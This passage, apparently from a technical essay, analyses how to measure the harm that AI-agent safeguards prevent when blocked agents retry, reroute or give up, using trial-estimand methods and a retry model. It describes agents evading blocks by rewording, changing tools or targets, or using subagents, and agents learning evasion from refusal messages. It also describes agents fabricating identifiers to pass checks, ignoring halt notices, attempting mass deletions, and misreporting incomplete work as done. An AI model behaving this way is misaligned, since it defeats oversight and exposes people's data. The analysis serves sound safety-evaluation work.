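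Adding up Δ₃ over the two blocks gives 1, which is the right answer. If the safeguard had switched off after the first block, the second upload would have gone through, so the first block has a Δ₃ of 0. After the second block, the agent would have given up even with the safeguard off, so that block has a Δ₃ of 1.

This holds in general. Let W_k be the average harm if the safeguard makes its first k blocks and then switches off. W₀ is the harm without a safeguard and, if no run has more than n blocks, W_n is the harm with the safeguard on throughout. W_{k−1} and W_k differ only in whether block k takes place, with the safeguard off afterwards. Their difference is therefore the average Δ₃ of block k, counting zero for runs that never reach it. When the differences are added, the terms in between cancel:

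(W₀ − W₁) + (W₁ − W₂) + … + (W_{n−1} − W_n) = W₀ − W_n = Δ₄.

The result assumes that the safeguard affects a run only through its blocks. If the agent's instructions describe the safeguard, the agent may behave differently from its first step, and the sum will not include that effect. An ordinary log is also not enough to measure Δ₃, because measuring it requires switching the safeguard off partway through a run, which is acceptable only where the agent can do no real damage.

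### A retry as an intercurrent event

Drug trials have a similar difficulty when patients stop or switch treatments. ICH defines an intercurrent event as one that occurs after treatment begins and affects what the measurements mean or whether they exist. Taking an additional medicine is one example. For the upload, treatment begins with the safeguard's decision, and a retry or reroute is an intercurrent event. A successful retry is like a control-group patient getting the trial drug elsewhere. The run belongs to the "blocked" group, but the file becomes public as it would have in the "allowed" group.

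Kahan and colleagues separate events that modify treatment from truncating events, such as death, after which the outcome no longer exists. If the agent's run ends, the customers' records will still be either exposed or private at the horizon, so ending the run isn't a truncating event here.

Missing data is a different problem. If a crash cuts off the log after the block, the analyst does not know whether the agent emailed the file. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Amiri and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of more than 2,500 long agent runs, has a separate outcome, Indeterminate, for runs that a tool failure or an interruption left unresolved. Counting such runs as harmless would make a safeguard look better each time the logging failed.

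ICH describes five strategies for intercurrent events, and each changes the question. The answers can differ widely, as an invented example shows. Suppose there are 100 copies of the run at the moment when the agent proposes the upload. If the safeguard allows the upload, the file becomes public in 80 copies, and in the other 20 the site rejects the file and the agent gives up. If the safeguard blocks it, the agent accepts the refusal in 60 copies and tries again in 40, and the file becomes public in 30 of those 40. The 80 copies in which an allowed upload succeeds are made up of 45 of the 60 in which the agent would accept a refusal and 35 of the 40 in which it would try again.

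| Strategy | Question about the upload | Leaks prevented per 100 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | How many fewer files are public by the horizon, whatever the agent does after the block? | 80 − 30 = 50 |
| Hypothetical | How many fewer would be public if the agent could not try again? | 80 − 0 = 80 |
| Composite | How many fewer copies end in a leak or a further attempt after a block? | 80 − 40 = 40 |
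| While on treatment | How many fewer files become public before any further attempt? | 80 − 0 = 80 |
| Principal stratum | How many fewer are public among copies where the agent would accept a refusal? | 45 of 60, or 75 |

The main figure should come from the treatment policy strategy, which uses the state of the file at the horizon and counts whatever the agent did after the block as part of the block's effect. If the safeguard stays on afterwards, the result is Δ₂. Kahan and colleagues add the condition that the intercurrent event must also occur in routine use, so a test that permits one retry does not measure the effect of a block in a product that permits twenty. ICH also suggests reporting how often the event occurred under each treatment, so the figure of 50 prevented leaks should appear with the fact that the agent tried again in 40% of blocked copies.

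This strategy can mislead a company that wants to show that a cheaper safeguard is no worse than its present one. ICH warns that treatment groups can look more alike after patients stop the assigned treatment or add another. If agents use the browser to get around both safeguards, about the same number of files will leak under each, even if the cheaper one misses far more direct uploads. The company should then also compare the safeguards with the browser route closed.

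That extra test would be a hypothetical strategy with a clear scenario. "If the agent had not tried again" is too vague because it doesn't say why the agent stopped. Kahan and colleagues discuss patients who stop the asthma drug because it gives them headaches. These patients might have stayed on the drug if they had taken a painkiller, taken a lower dose or been made to continue by their doctors, and the outcomes might differ. Likewise, the agent might not have tried again because the software ended the run, because an administrator had closed every other route or because it accepted the refusal and sent a cleaned log. The user's task stays unfinished in the first case but not in the last. The hypothetical figure is defensible when a company could bring about the scenario, for example by removing the agent's email tool, but not as a claim about the product as sold.

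A composite outcome is useful to a security team that treats a second attempt as a separate incident, but it doesn't measure prevented harm. It also puts the safeguard at a disadvantage here, because a retry after a block cannot happen in a run where the safeguard allowed the upload. Kahan and colleagues advise against using a composite outcome for events that affect only one group. A fairer version would count, in both groups, any later attempt to expose the file. *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, has a comparable rule for task completion. An episode ends and counts as unsuccessful if the guardrail approves none of the agent's proposals within a fixed number of retries.

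The while-on-treatment figure is not defensible as a measure of prevented harm, because it counts harm from a blocked copy only until the first retry, perhaps seconds after the block, but counts harm from an allowed copy until the horizon. Kahan and colleagues warn that comparing outcomes at different times can make a treatment look effective when it does nothing.

Principal stratum strategies restrict the comparison to subjects who would, or would not, have the intercurrent event. Kahan and colleagues recommend one for FLO-ELA, a trial of two ways of giving fluids during emergency bowel surgery. Some operations are cancelled after patients are assigned to a group, and those patients cannot benefit from either method. The fluid method does not affect whether a surgeon cancels, so the researchers can leave those patients out. An agent's retry, by contrast, happens because of the block. The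 allowed runs do not show which agents would have accepted a refusal, and since a model's choices vary, there may be no fixed answer for a given run. Leaving out the persistent copies also removes the cases where the block did least, which in the example are 40 copies in which it prevented only 5 leaks. The figure of 75 should not be the headline result, though it can help explain where a safeguard works.

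Each other type of event after the block needs its own rule, and ICH allows the strategies to differ. Suppose a user opens the list of recent denials and approves the upload. If users do this in ordinary work, the resulting leak belongs in the treatment policy figure. If only testers do it, to save time, the analyst has reason to estimate what would have happened without their approvals.

### "Blocked" is more than one treatment

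So far, d = 1 has stood for any block, but a blocked agent continues from whatever the safeguard sends back. In *Adapting the Interface, Not the Model*, Xu, Wen and Li (2026) write the output of their checking layer as EXEC(a), which runs the action a, or BLOCK(m), which returns the message m to the model. Their layer stops commands that are certain to fail rather than dangerous ones, but the same notation works for a safeguard. Y(1, on) becomes Y(BLOCK(m), on), and each kind of message is a separate treatment.

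After a bare refusal, the agent learns only that the upload did not run. It may mistake this for a technical fault and repeat the command. If the safeguard explains that the log contains customer records, the agent can remove them, but it could also compress the file so that the safeguard no longer recognises the contents. With an invitation to revise, the safeguard also asks for a new proposal and then checks it. A forced stop ends the run, and only the user can start another attempt.

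Differences of this kind can have large effects. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built TRIAD, a system whose guard model returns proceed, refuse or update for each proposal. If the response is refuse, the agent writes a message declining the task and the run ends. If it is update, the agent receives criticism and revises its plan, up to a fixed number of times. They tested TRIAD on tasks with malicious instructions hidden in tool results, using either their own guard model, Tri-Guard, or TS-Guard, which was built to give safety ratings.

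| Agent | Guard model | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | None | 99.5% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | TS-Guard | 4.2% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | Tri-Guard | 6.1% | 61.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | None | 27.4% | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | TS-Guard | 3.5% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | Tri-Guard | 11.4% | 72.8% |

With Qwen3-32B, the two guards prevented nearly the same share of attacks but left the user with very different results. With GPT-5.1, the guard that invites revision let through about three times as many attacks as the other. The guard models may also detect different things, so the kind of response may not explain the whole gap.

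Other evidence suggests that inviting an agent to revise does not always change the level of harm. *RAIL Guard* (2026) found no significant safety benefit from plan revision over a plain check before each action (p = 0.614). No agent moved to a different unsafe tool call in 31 attempts at revision, but with so few attempts the true rate could still be as high as about 9%. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) varies the explanation and the risk assessment, and separately tracks whether the agent revises its proposal, whether the check admits it and how the run ends. A message can improve one of these results without improving the others.

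How long the message stays in the agent's context also matters. Sun and colleagues put the criticism in a temporary context, and only the action that finally runs enters the permanent history. In Xu and colleagues' system, the block stays in the history. Even if both systems used identical wording, only Xu and colleagues' agent would still have a record of the refusal ten steps later.

Some products combine several kinds of block. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), the guardrail sends corrective feedback and lets the agent retry up to a set limit, then blocks the call permanently and alerts a person. ICH allows a treatment to be a sequence of interventions, so an analyst can treat these steps as one treatment if the estimand describes them. Without that description, a vendor could change the reported amount of prevented harm by rewriting its refusal message, even though the safeguard blocked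 the same proposals.

### A sentence that states the estimand

*Eliminating Ambiguous Treatment Effects Using Estimands* lists five things that an estimand typically specifies: the population, the treatments compared, the outcome, the summary measure and the handling of intercurrent events. For a safeguard, the treatments include the kind of block and whether the safeguard stays on. The following template covers Δ₂ and Δ₃:

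> The estimand is the difference in [average harm, with its unit] by [horizon] between allowing the proposed action and [kind of block]. It covers runs of [agent and version] on [type of task] where the agent proposes [action] and [safeguard and version] would block it. Under both alternatives, the safeguard is [on or off] afterwards, and the difference is taken [regardless of, or in a stated scenario without,] [later events].

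A company that wanted Δ₂ for the file upload could complete it like this:

> We consider runs of our support agent, version 2, on bug-report tasks where the agent proposes to upload a file containing customer records to a public site and version 3 of our safeguard would block the upload. We compare allowing the upload with refusing it and giving a one-sentence reason. The estimand is the difference between these two cases in the average number of customers whose records are exposed by midnight on the day after the decision. Version 3 of the safeguard stays on afterwards in both cases, and we count all exposures by the deadline whether or not the agent retries, the agent finds another route or the user later gives approval.

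## How retries inflate counts of prevented harm

A company that has defined its estimand may still have only a log of blocks to work with. A simple model with two probabilities shows how far a count of those blocks can be from the harm prevented. The catch rate, c, is the probability that the safeguard blocks a harmful proposal. The retry probability, r, is the probability that a blocked agent tries again to bring about the same harmful outcome, by the same route or a different one.

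Suppose again that an agent proposes to upload a file of customer records to a public site, and let the harm be 1 if the records become public. Without the safeguard, the first attempt succeeds. The safeguard blocks each attempt with probability c, and after each block the agent tries again with probability r. The agent stops once the records are public. This simple case shows where the error comes from, though real agents will break all of these assumptions to some degree.

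### Residual harm, prevented harm and blocks

Let H be the residual harm, which here is the probability that the records become public despite the safeguard. The first attempt gets through with probability 1 − c. If the safeguard blocks it, the agent is back where it started with probability r, and the chance of a leak is H again. So

H = (1 − c) + crH, which gives H = (1 − c)/(1 − cr).

The harm without the safeguard is 1, so the prevented harm is

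1 − H = c(1 − r)/(1 − cr).

The expected number of blocks, B, follows in the same way. The first attempt produces a block with probability c, and each block leads with probability r to another attempt that has the same prospects:

B = c(1 + rB), which gives B = c/(1 − cr).

Prevented harm divided by the number of blocks equals 1 − r, where r is the probability that the agent tries again after a block. The catch rate cancels out because a block prevents the leak only if the agent then gives up.

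With c = 0.8 and r = 0.75, 1,000 attempt series would on average go like this:

| Attempt | Series that reach it | Leaks | Blocks | Agent gives up | Agent tries again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 200 | 800 | 200 | 600 |
| 2 | 600 | 120 | 480 | 120 | 360 |
| 3 | 360 | 72 | 288 | 72 | 216 |
| 4 and later | 216 | 108 | 432 | 108 | |
| Total | | 500 | 2,000 | 500 | |

The safeguard blocks two actions per series but prevents only half of the leaks. A team that counts each block as one harm prevented would report 2,000 prevented leaks, four times the true figure. The safeguard's 80% score in a test of single actions can be accurate even though it prevents only 50% of the harm.

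The same conversion applies to published catch rates. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic found that Claude Code's classifier blocked 89% of dangerous commands. The study tested the classifier's decision on only one command per session, so it measured the catch rate, c, but not the retry rate, r. If blocked agents tried again half the time, the classifier would prevent 80% of the harm. If they tried again three quarters of the time, it would prevent 67%.

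Removing duplicates from the log only partly corrects the count. If the team counts each series once, however many blocks it contains, the total falls from 2,000 to 800, but in 300 of those 800 series the agent got through on a later attempt. The deduplicated count only reproduces the team's 80% catch rate (800 in 1,000).

In *LEANGUARD* (2026), a study of guardrails verified with the proof-checking program Lean, the small model Qwen3.5-2B made 271 blocked calls for 141 distinct denied actions, or about 1.9 per action, when the guardrail refused without giving feedback. With feedback, the average fell to 1.4. Across all the models in the study, blocked calls dropped from 983 to 719 with feedback, so measuring success by the number of blocks would make the guardrail look about a quarter less useful.

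A rising block count is just as hard to interpret, because nearly the same increase can accompany either fewer prevented leaks or more. If the retry probability in the model rises from 0.75 to 0.9, blocks rise from 2,000 to 2,857 while prevented leaks fall from 500 to 286. If the catch rate rises from 0.8 to 0.9 instead, blocks rise to 2,769 and prevented leaks rise to 692.

Apprehensions at the US border can also increase when people make more repeat attempts, even if the number of people trying to cross stays the same (TRAC, 2022). According to the Bipartisan Policy Center, the US border agency put the repeat rate at 27% in the 2021 fiscal year and said that its total of encounters somewhat overstated the number of individuals.

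### Why the log understates retries

Counting how often one block follows another in the log underestimates the retry probability r, because it leaves out retries that the safeguard missed. In the example, the agent tried again after 1,500 of the 2,000 blocks, or 75%. The safeguard blocked 1,200 of those retries and missed the other 300, which appear in the log as ordinary allowed actions. An analyst who counted only the blocked retries would put r at 60%, credit each block with 0.4 of a prevented leak, and get a total of 800 again.

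The share of blocks that are repeats equals c × r, so an analyst who knows r from another source can calculate c. The US Department of Homeland Security does something similar at the southern border. *Border Security Metrics*, a 2024 report by GAO, Congress's audit office, explains the method, called a repeated trials model. A research centre asks people whom the United States has returned to Mexico whether they intend to cross again. The department uses the answers to estimate what share have given up, then combines that with its records of repeat apprehensions to estimate the apprehension rate. For 2020, it estimated that 71% had given up and that the apprehension rate was 66%, with a likely range of 60% to 74%.

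Such an estimate is sensitive to error in r. When the department refined its method, the estimated share giving up fell by only 1 to 3 percentage points, but the estimated apprehension rate fell by as much as 7 points. This happens because the apprehension rate is the repeat share divided by r, which is a small number. If 71% give up, r is 0.29, and an apprehension rate of 0.66 gives a repeat share of about 0.19. If 68% give up, r is 0.32, and the same repeat share implies an apprehension rate of about 0.60.

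GAO also criticised the department because it had not reassessed its model of who gives up since 2016, although the people crossing had changed a great deal. By 2021 the wider method used only about a fifth of southwest border apprehensions, partly because it excluded non-Mexicans. A retry probability measured on an agent could similarly go out of date when the developer replaces the underlying model.

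### What a limit on denials changes

Many products stop or interrupt an agent after a certain number of blocks. If the series always ends at the nth block in a row, the residual harm is

(1 − c)(1 + cr + (cr)² + … + (cr)ⁿ⁻¹) = (1 − c)(1 − (cr)ⁿ)/(1 − cr).

With a limit of three attempts, the expected number of leaks per series is 0.2 × (1 + 0.6 + 0.36) = 0.392. In the table, the limit removes the 108 leaks and 432 blocks in the row for the fourth and later attempts. Prevented harm rises from 0.5 to 0.608, but blocks per series fall from 2 to 1.57, so the safeguard would seem to have got worse if it were judged by the number of blocks.

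The gain depends on the series of retries ending. When no user was present, Claude Code originally ended the process at the limit, which corresponds to a residual harm of 0.392. Under the later rule, the agent keeps working and the residual harm returns to 0.5. The permanent block in *GuardianAgentBench* applies to a tool call, so an agent with a second tool may still be able to reach the same outcome unless the person who receives the alert steps in.

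When a user is present, Claude Code hands them the decision. Suppose the user sees the fourth attempt, which an agent makes in 21.6% of series, and a refusal ends the series. If the user approves it every time, the residual harm is 0.392 + 0.216 = 0.608, which is worse than having no limit. The user has to refuse at least half of these requests to do better than the safeguard would with no limit.

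The testers in Anthropic's study refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands they saw. At that rate, the residual harm would be about 0.58. But the testers met the dangerous command among routine prompts, and a user whom Claude Code interrupts after three blocks has more reason to read carefully. Whether handing the decision to the user helps depends largely on whether the user can see that the request follows three blocks.

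### Dividing the credit between blocks

A company may still want to know what each block achieved, for example to compare the rules that triggered them. The credits should then add up to the harm that the whole safeguard prevented. The comparisons Δ₁ (the harm of the blocked action alone), Δ₂ (this decision, with the safeguard on afterwards) and Δ₃ (this decision, with the safeguard off afterwards) give different results for the series without a limit:

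| Comparison | Credit per block | With c = 0.8 and r = 0.75 | Total for two blocks | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Δ₁ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 times |
| Δ₂ | (1 − r)/(1 − cr) | 0.625 | 1.25 | 2.5 times |
| Δ₃ | 1 − r | 0.25 | 0.5 | None |

Under Δ₂, allowing the upload causes a harm of 1, while blocking it leaves a 0.75 chance of another attempt, which leaks the records with probability 0.5. The credit for the block is therefore 1 − 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625. Adding these credits across blocks gives too high a total because Δ₂ can credit the same prevented leak to more than one block, as in the earlier two-block example. Under Δ₃, no later block prevents the leak, so any retry leaks the records and the credit is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25.

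The earlier argument that Δ₃ adds up correctly averaged over all first blocks, then all second blocks, and so on. A more general result, now called the performance difference lemma, gives each decision its own credit in the situation where the safeguard made it. Kakade and Langford (2002) proved it in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, a paper on the branch of machine learning that studies how to choose actions to earn rewards over time.

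A policy is a rule that sets the probability of each action in each situation. The policies to compare here belong to the safeguard. "On" blocks a harmful proposal with probability c, and "off" allows everything. Let V(s) be the average harm still to come from situation s if the safeguard is off. Let Q(s, d) be the average harm still to come if the safeguard makes decision d now and is off afterwards. The advantage of the decision is

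A(s, d) = Q(s, d) − V(s).

In Kakade and Langford's setting a positive advantage is good, because they add up rewards. Here the quantity is harm, so a useful block has a negative advantage. The lemma states that

average harm with "on" − average harm with "off" = average over "on" runs of the sum of A(s, d) across all decisions.

To see why, take one guarded run with T decisions, made in situations s₁ to s_T. Let h_t be the harm that occurs between decision t and the next one, so the total harm is h₁ + h₂ + … + h_T. Now add V(s_{t+1}) to each term and subtract V(s_t). Every V in the middle of the run appears once with a plus and once with a minus. V is zero after the run ends, so only the first one is left over:

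h₁ + … + h_T = V(s₁) + Σ [h_t + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)].

We next average each bracket over everything that could follow decision d_t. The first two terms become Q(s_t, d_t), the harm to come after that decision with the safeguard off, so the bracket becomes A(s_t, d_t). The average of V(s₁) is the harm without the safeguard. Moving that average to the left-hand side gives the lemma.

In the upload example, V is 1 whenever the agent makes an attempt, because nothing would stop it. If the safeguard allows the attempt, the harm is 1 and nothing more can happen, so the bracket is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the safeguard blocks it, the immediate harm is 0 and the agent has a 0.75 chance of trying again, so the bracket averages 0 + 0.75 − 1 = −0.25. Two blocks per series therefore reduce the expected harm by 2 × 0.25 = 0.5.

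The original lemma covers processes that never end and gives less weight to later rewards, which adds a factor to the formula. An agent's run ends, and a leak on the fifth attempt is as bad as one on the first, so the finite version without that weighting applies here. Sun (2021), in *Note on Performance Difference Lemma*, proves the original by repeating one step indefinitely and leaves the finite version as an exercise. *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) proves a finite version with a cancelling sum like the one above.

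The situation s must contain everything that affects what happens next, which for a language model includes the whole history of the run. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) applies the lemma with the full sequence of earlier steps as the state. The credits therefore still add up even if the agent remembers its refusals and behaves differently after each one.

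The values of individual blocks also add up correctly when denials are limited, although they are no longer equal. With a limit of three denials, the first and second blocks count for 0.25 each, but the third counts for 1 because the agent cannot try again. A series has on average 0.8 first blocks, 0.48 second blocks and 0.288 third blocks, so the total is 0.25 × (0.8 + 0.48) + 0.288 = 0.608, which matches the earlier figure.

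The lemma depends on which runs the analyst averages over. Kakade and Langford warn of a mismatch when an analyst measures advantages in situations that one policy reaches and applies them to another policy. Suppose a team has only logs from before it installed the safeguard. The first upload succeeds in those runs, so they contain no second attempts. If the team credits Δ₃ to each upload that the safeguard would have blocked, it gets 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 per series, which is too low.

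Swapping the two policies in the lemma shows that prevented harm also equals the sum of c × Δ₂ over the proposals in unguarded runs. Here that sum is 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. So Δ₃ is the right credit for guarded runs and Δ₂ for unguarded ones.

In either case the credits depend on what the agent does after a refusal, and an unguarded log contains no refusals. *agent-risk* (2026) used 7,200 recorded episodes in which every action went through, with saved copies of the sandbox from just before the riskiest steps. To see what the agent would do next, the researchers restarted it from those copies after a refusal. Their estimates of harm under two safeguards came within 0.015 of the results of live tests. A simpler calculation that skipped the blocked calls got the amount of harm wrong, although it happened to support the right decision on whether to approve each safeguard.

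### When the assumptions fail

The following table changes one assumption at a time and keeps c = 0.8 for the first attempt and r = 0.75 throughout. Figures are per attempt series, except in the last row, where they are per run.

| Change | Blocks | Prevented harm | Prevented harm per block |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Later attempts do half the harm | 2.00 | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| Later attempts do twice the harm | 2.00 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
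| Safeguard catches 30% of later attempts | 1.03 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Safeguard catches 95% of later attempts | 2.78 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Agent learns to evade the safeguard | 1.28 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Four false blocks per series | 6.00 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Run has five harms in a row, and giving up ends them all | 3.88 | 4.03 | 1.04 |

**Less severe substitutes.** A blocked agent may do something less harmful instead, such as emailing the file to one contractor rather than publishing it. If every later attempt would do half the harm of the first, prevented harm rises from 0.5 to 0.65. The first block prevents 1 − 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625, because an agent that gets through afterwards does less harm. Each later block prevents only 0.125.

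The effect reverses if later attempts are more destructive. If they do twice the original harm, the first block has a credit of −0.5, and prevented harm falls to 0.2. If they do more than about 2.7 times the original harm, the company would be better off without the safeguard, even though it still catches 80% of harmful proposals.

Safeguards often recognise the obvious route better than the alternatives. If the safeguard catches 80% of direct uploads but only 30% of later attempts through the browser, prevented harm falls to 0.26. The credit per block stays at 0.25 because it depends only on whether the agent gives up. The original formula covers the whole series of attempts, so it needs a catch rate pooled across all of them rather than one measured only on first attempts. Here the safeguard blocks an average of 1.03 out of 1.77 attempts, or 58%, and using 0.58 in the formula gives the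 correct 0.26.

Some routes may bypass the safeguard. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) tested seven models on harmful requests and gave them a tool for fetching web pages. The models could also answer from their training, without any tool call for a safeguard to check. Counting those answers raised Mistral-7B's harm rate from 7.8% to 67.2% and the average across all seven models by 11.2 percentage points. No safeguard had blocked these models, so the study shows that the route exists but doesn't measure how often agents take it after being blocked. If every later attempt in the retry model took such a route, prevented harm would be 0.2.

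An agent can learn from a refusal's explanation how to get past the safeguard. Suppose the catch rate falls with each attempt, from 80% to 60%, 40%, 20% and then zero. Prevented harm drops to 0.32. But the explanation may also persuade the agent to stop. If it lowers the retry probability to 0.5 and the catch rate falls as before, prevented harm is 0.55, slightly better than with no explanation and no learning. A company has to measure both effects to tell whether longer refusal messages are safer.

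Every false block adds to the count without preventing any harm. Anthropic found that its classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from its own staff. Even a rate this low can distort the count, because harmless actions are far more common than harmful ones. Suppose 10,000 harmless actions occur alongside ten attempt series. The log would contain about 40 false blocks and 20 correct ones, but the safeguard would have prevented only five harms, so counting blocks would overstate its effect twelvefold.

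Anthropic says that a false block usually leads to one retry, after which the agent generally finds another way. If that other way is dangerous, the false block has caused harm. If this happens after two of the 40 false blocks, the net number of harms prevented falls from five to three.

False blocks also distort the retry probability, because retrying is often the right response to one. In *LEANGUARD*, some agents met the requirement behind a refusal, for instance by looking up the user or getting confirmation, and then reissued the call. Feedback raised these recoveries from 5.5% to 9.1% of denied actions. An analyst who counted them as renewed attempts at harm would overestimate r and underestimate the harm the safeguard prevented.

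**Blocks that prevent several harms.** The model assumes that the agent stops once the harm is done, but many tasks involve a list of targets. Suppose an agent plans to delete five shared tables in sequence, and if it gives up on one, it abandons the rest. Without the safeguard, all five tables are lost. With it, the agent gives up at the first table half the time, and the expected loss is about 0.97 tables. On average, the safeguard prevents 4.03 losses with 3.88 blocks, so the block count slightly understates the harm prevented. Each block has a 0.25 chance of making the agent give up, so a block at the first table prevents an average of 0.25 × 5 = 1.25 losses, while one at the last prevents 0.25.

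Blocking a single command can prevent many losses. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (groups of running programs on a computing cluster) and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors. If the agent gives up after a block like that, the log has only one entry for all the losses prevented.

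## Sorting what agents do after a block

To estimate the retry probability r from a log, an analyst has to know which entries are attempts at the same harmful outcome. Logs rarely record this. They list proposals and decisions chronologically, so an email at 10:50 could be new work or the fifth attempt to send a file that the safeguard has been blocking since 10:00. Someone has to read the entries after each block and decide which ones are attempts at the same outcome. The rule they use can change both the estimate of r and the number of harms the safeguard seems to have prevented.

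### From a raw log to attempt series

The first step is to collect the whole run in one place, including the actions of any subagents, the user's messages, the tool outputs and whatever happened after the user restarted a stopped turn. The next is to separate the safeguard's refusals from other failures. Of the 1,702 calls that *LEANGUARD* stopped on its main benchmark, 72 were stopped because of faults in the software around the guardrail. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) studied airline and retail agents, some of which had a verifier, in which the same language model uses a separate prompt to check each proposed action before it runs. Its count of episodes with an "intervention" includes those in which the environment rejected a malformed call, although such rejections have nothing to do with safety.

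Time-outs need their own label because a timed-out action may have run, whereas a blocked one certainly didn't. Repeating an action that timed out could therefore do the damage twice. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) treats a retry after a time-out as justified only if the tool guarantees that a repeat has no extra effect or there is proof that the first call never ran.

An "allowed" entry can also be misleading. In Sah and colleagues' system, the agent gets up to three attempts per turn, and then the last proposal runs by default even if the verifier still rejects it. The researchers audit these actions and count any violation as unsafe, but a team that tallied only rejections would record several successful blocks just before the harmful action ran.

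The next step is to record, for each block, which resource the action would have changed and who would have lost what. The block alone doesn't establish this. *POLAR* (2026) describes a safeguard that stops calls whose effects the agent could not reverse, and it recorded 1,745 blocked decisions. The retail tools it blocked most often included those for returning, exchanging and cancelling orders, which customers may legitimately ask for. The paper notes that its log does not label each blocked call as harmful. If the action would have harmed nobody, the block belongs in a separate group and doesn't start a series.

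The next step for the remaining blocks is to read forward to the cut-off, link every later action that would have the same harmful effect, and give each one a class. The example in the table is the agent that tried to upload a log file of customer records for an outside contractor who has no right to see them.

| Class | What the agent does after the blocked upload | Another attempt at the harm? |
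|---|---|---|
| Identical retry | Issues the same upload again | Yes |
| Rewording | Issues the same upload as a differently written command | Yes |
| Change of tool | Emails the same file to the contractor | Yes |
| Change of target | Uploads the same file to another public site | Yes |
| Split into smaller steps | Sends the records in several parts | Yes, counted once |
| Handover to a subagent | Tells a subagent to send the file | Yes |
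| Permitted reissue | Gets the approval that was missing, then issues the same upload | No |
| Safe alternative | Sends a copy without the customer records | No |
| Question to the user | Asks whether the contractor may have the records | No, but the series stays open |
| Stop | Reports that it could not send the file and proposes nothing more | No |

Only the first six classes count towards r. An action can fit two classes, as when a subagent uses a different tool, so labellers should be able to tick more than one. At the end of each series, they should record that the harm occurred, that it did not occur, or that the log is not enough to tell.

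### Where the classes are hard to tell apart

When the agent changes target, the new action belongs to the same series only if the same people would lose the same thing. If the agent gives up on the customer records and uploads staff passwords instead, other people are at risk and a new series begins. The labeller should still note which block came before the new series, because that block may have led the agent to target the passwords.

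A permitted reissue can match an identical retry word for word. The difference is whether the missing condition has been met since the block, and the evidence for that has to come from outside the agent's own text. LEANGUARD takes it from the live database and from a customer confirmation that is valid only once and for one exact action. Sah and colleagues found that most of the violations in their better-performing agents came from customer identifiers that the model had made up, which got it past a required identity check. A labeller who trusted the agent's account of what it had verified would have labelled those calls as permitted reissues.

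To judge whether an agent found a safe alternative, the end state is better evidence than the steps it took. In *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026), simulated customers try to talk a retail agent into forbidden actions. An episode counts as safe only if the agent never called a forbidden tool and the shop's database ended in the state that the approved actions would have produced. The agent need not follow a set sequence of calls. A refund must go to exactly the right place, but the reason on a support ticket may be worded differently. The benchmark also marks an episode as failed if the agent resists the customer but then refuses a legitimate request too. A count of prevented harm should keep that case separate, because the refund never went to the wrong place.

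Labellers also need a rule for what counts as stopping. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark on when agents should decline to act, includes one for broken or inadequate tools. An agent counts as abstaining if it reports that it cannot complete the task, but not if it substitutes other tools and presents the result as complete.

An agent's words are not enough to classify its response to a block. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) sent halt notices to agents during a routine server check. When the notice arrived as a message in the conversation, two older OpenAI models acknowledged it in all 20 trials and stopped in none. They typically finished their remaining commands and mentioned the notice afterwards. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which received the notice in the output of a command, stopped in 16 of 20 trials.

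Counting commands can also make an agent that stopped look as if it continued. In an earlier experiment, four Claude Code runs each executed one command whose output arrived together with a notice that automated access was prohibited. All four then declined to go further, but a rule that treated any command as proof of carrying on would have labelled them as continuing. The labeller should therefore look at what the agent did after it could have read the refusal. The notices in this experiment were polite requests that the agents could ignore, so the rates are weak evidence of how often agents stop after an actual block.

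### Linking by effect

Matching command text is the easiest way to link entries, and a program can do it. But it wrongly separates the upload from the email, which expose the same records, and wrongly links a forbidden upload to an identical one made after the data's owner approved it.

*AgentRoboCritic* (2026), a study of robots, offers a better model. It examines what agents do after a failed physical action, following the run from each failure to the first later action that shows a verified recovery by any route. In one run, the agent failed to grasp a ball inside a cup and then lifted the cup with the ball in it. This counted as a recovery because it prepared the pour that the task required. Lifting an empty gripper after a missed grasp did not count, even though the agent had intended to lift the gripper and succeeded. The same test can be applied to a safeguard by looking for harm instead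 of success, checking whether a later action caused the harm or would have caused it if the safeguard had let it through.

An invented run shows how much the rule matters.

| Time | Entry | Decision | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Upload customer records to site A | Blocked | First attempt |
| 10:01 | The same upload | Blocked | Identical retry |
| 10:02 | The same upload, written differently | Blocked | Rewording |
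| 10:05 | Upload customer records to site B | Blocked | Change of target |
| 10:20 | Ask the user about the contractor; no reply | None needed | Question |
| 10:50 | Email customer records to the contractor | Allowed | Change of tool |
| 11:10 | Upload staff passwords to site A | Blocked | First attempt, new series |
| 11:15 | Upload a copy without the passwords | Allowed | Safe alternative |

There are five blocks and one leak. The next table applies five linking rules to the same entries.

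| Linking rule | Series containing a block | Of these, series without a leak | Blocks followed by another attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 0% |
| Same command text | 4 | 4 | 20% |
| Same tool and destination | 2 | 2 | 60% |
| Same effect, gap of at most 30 minutes | 2 | 2 | 60% |
| Same effect, whole run | 2 | 1 | 80% |

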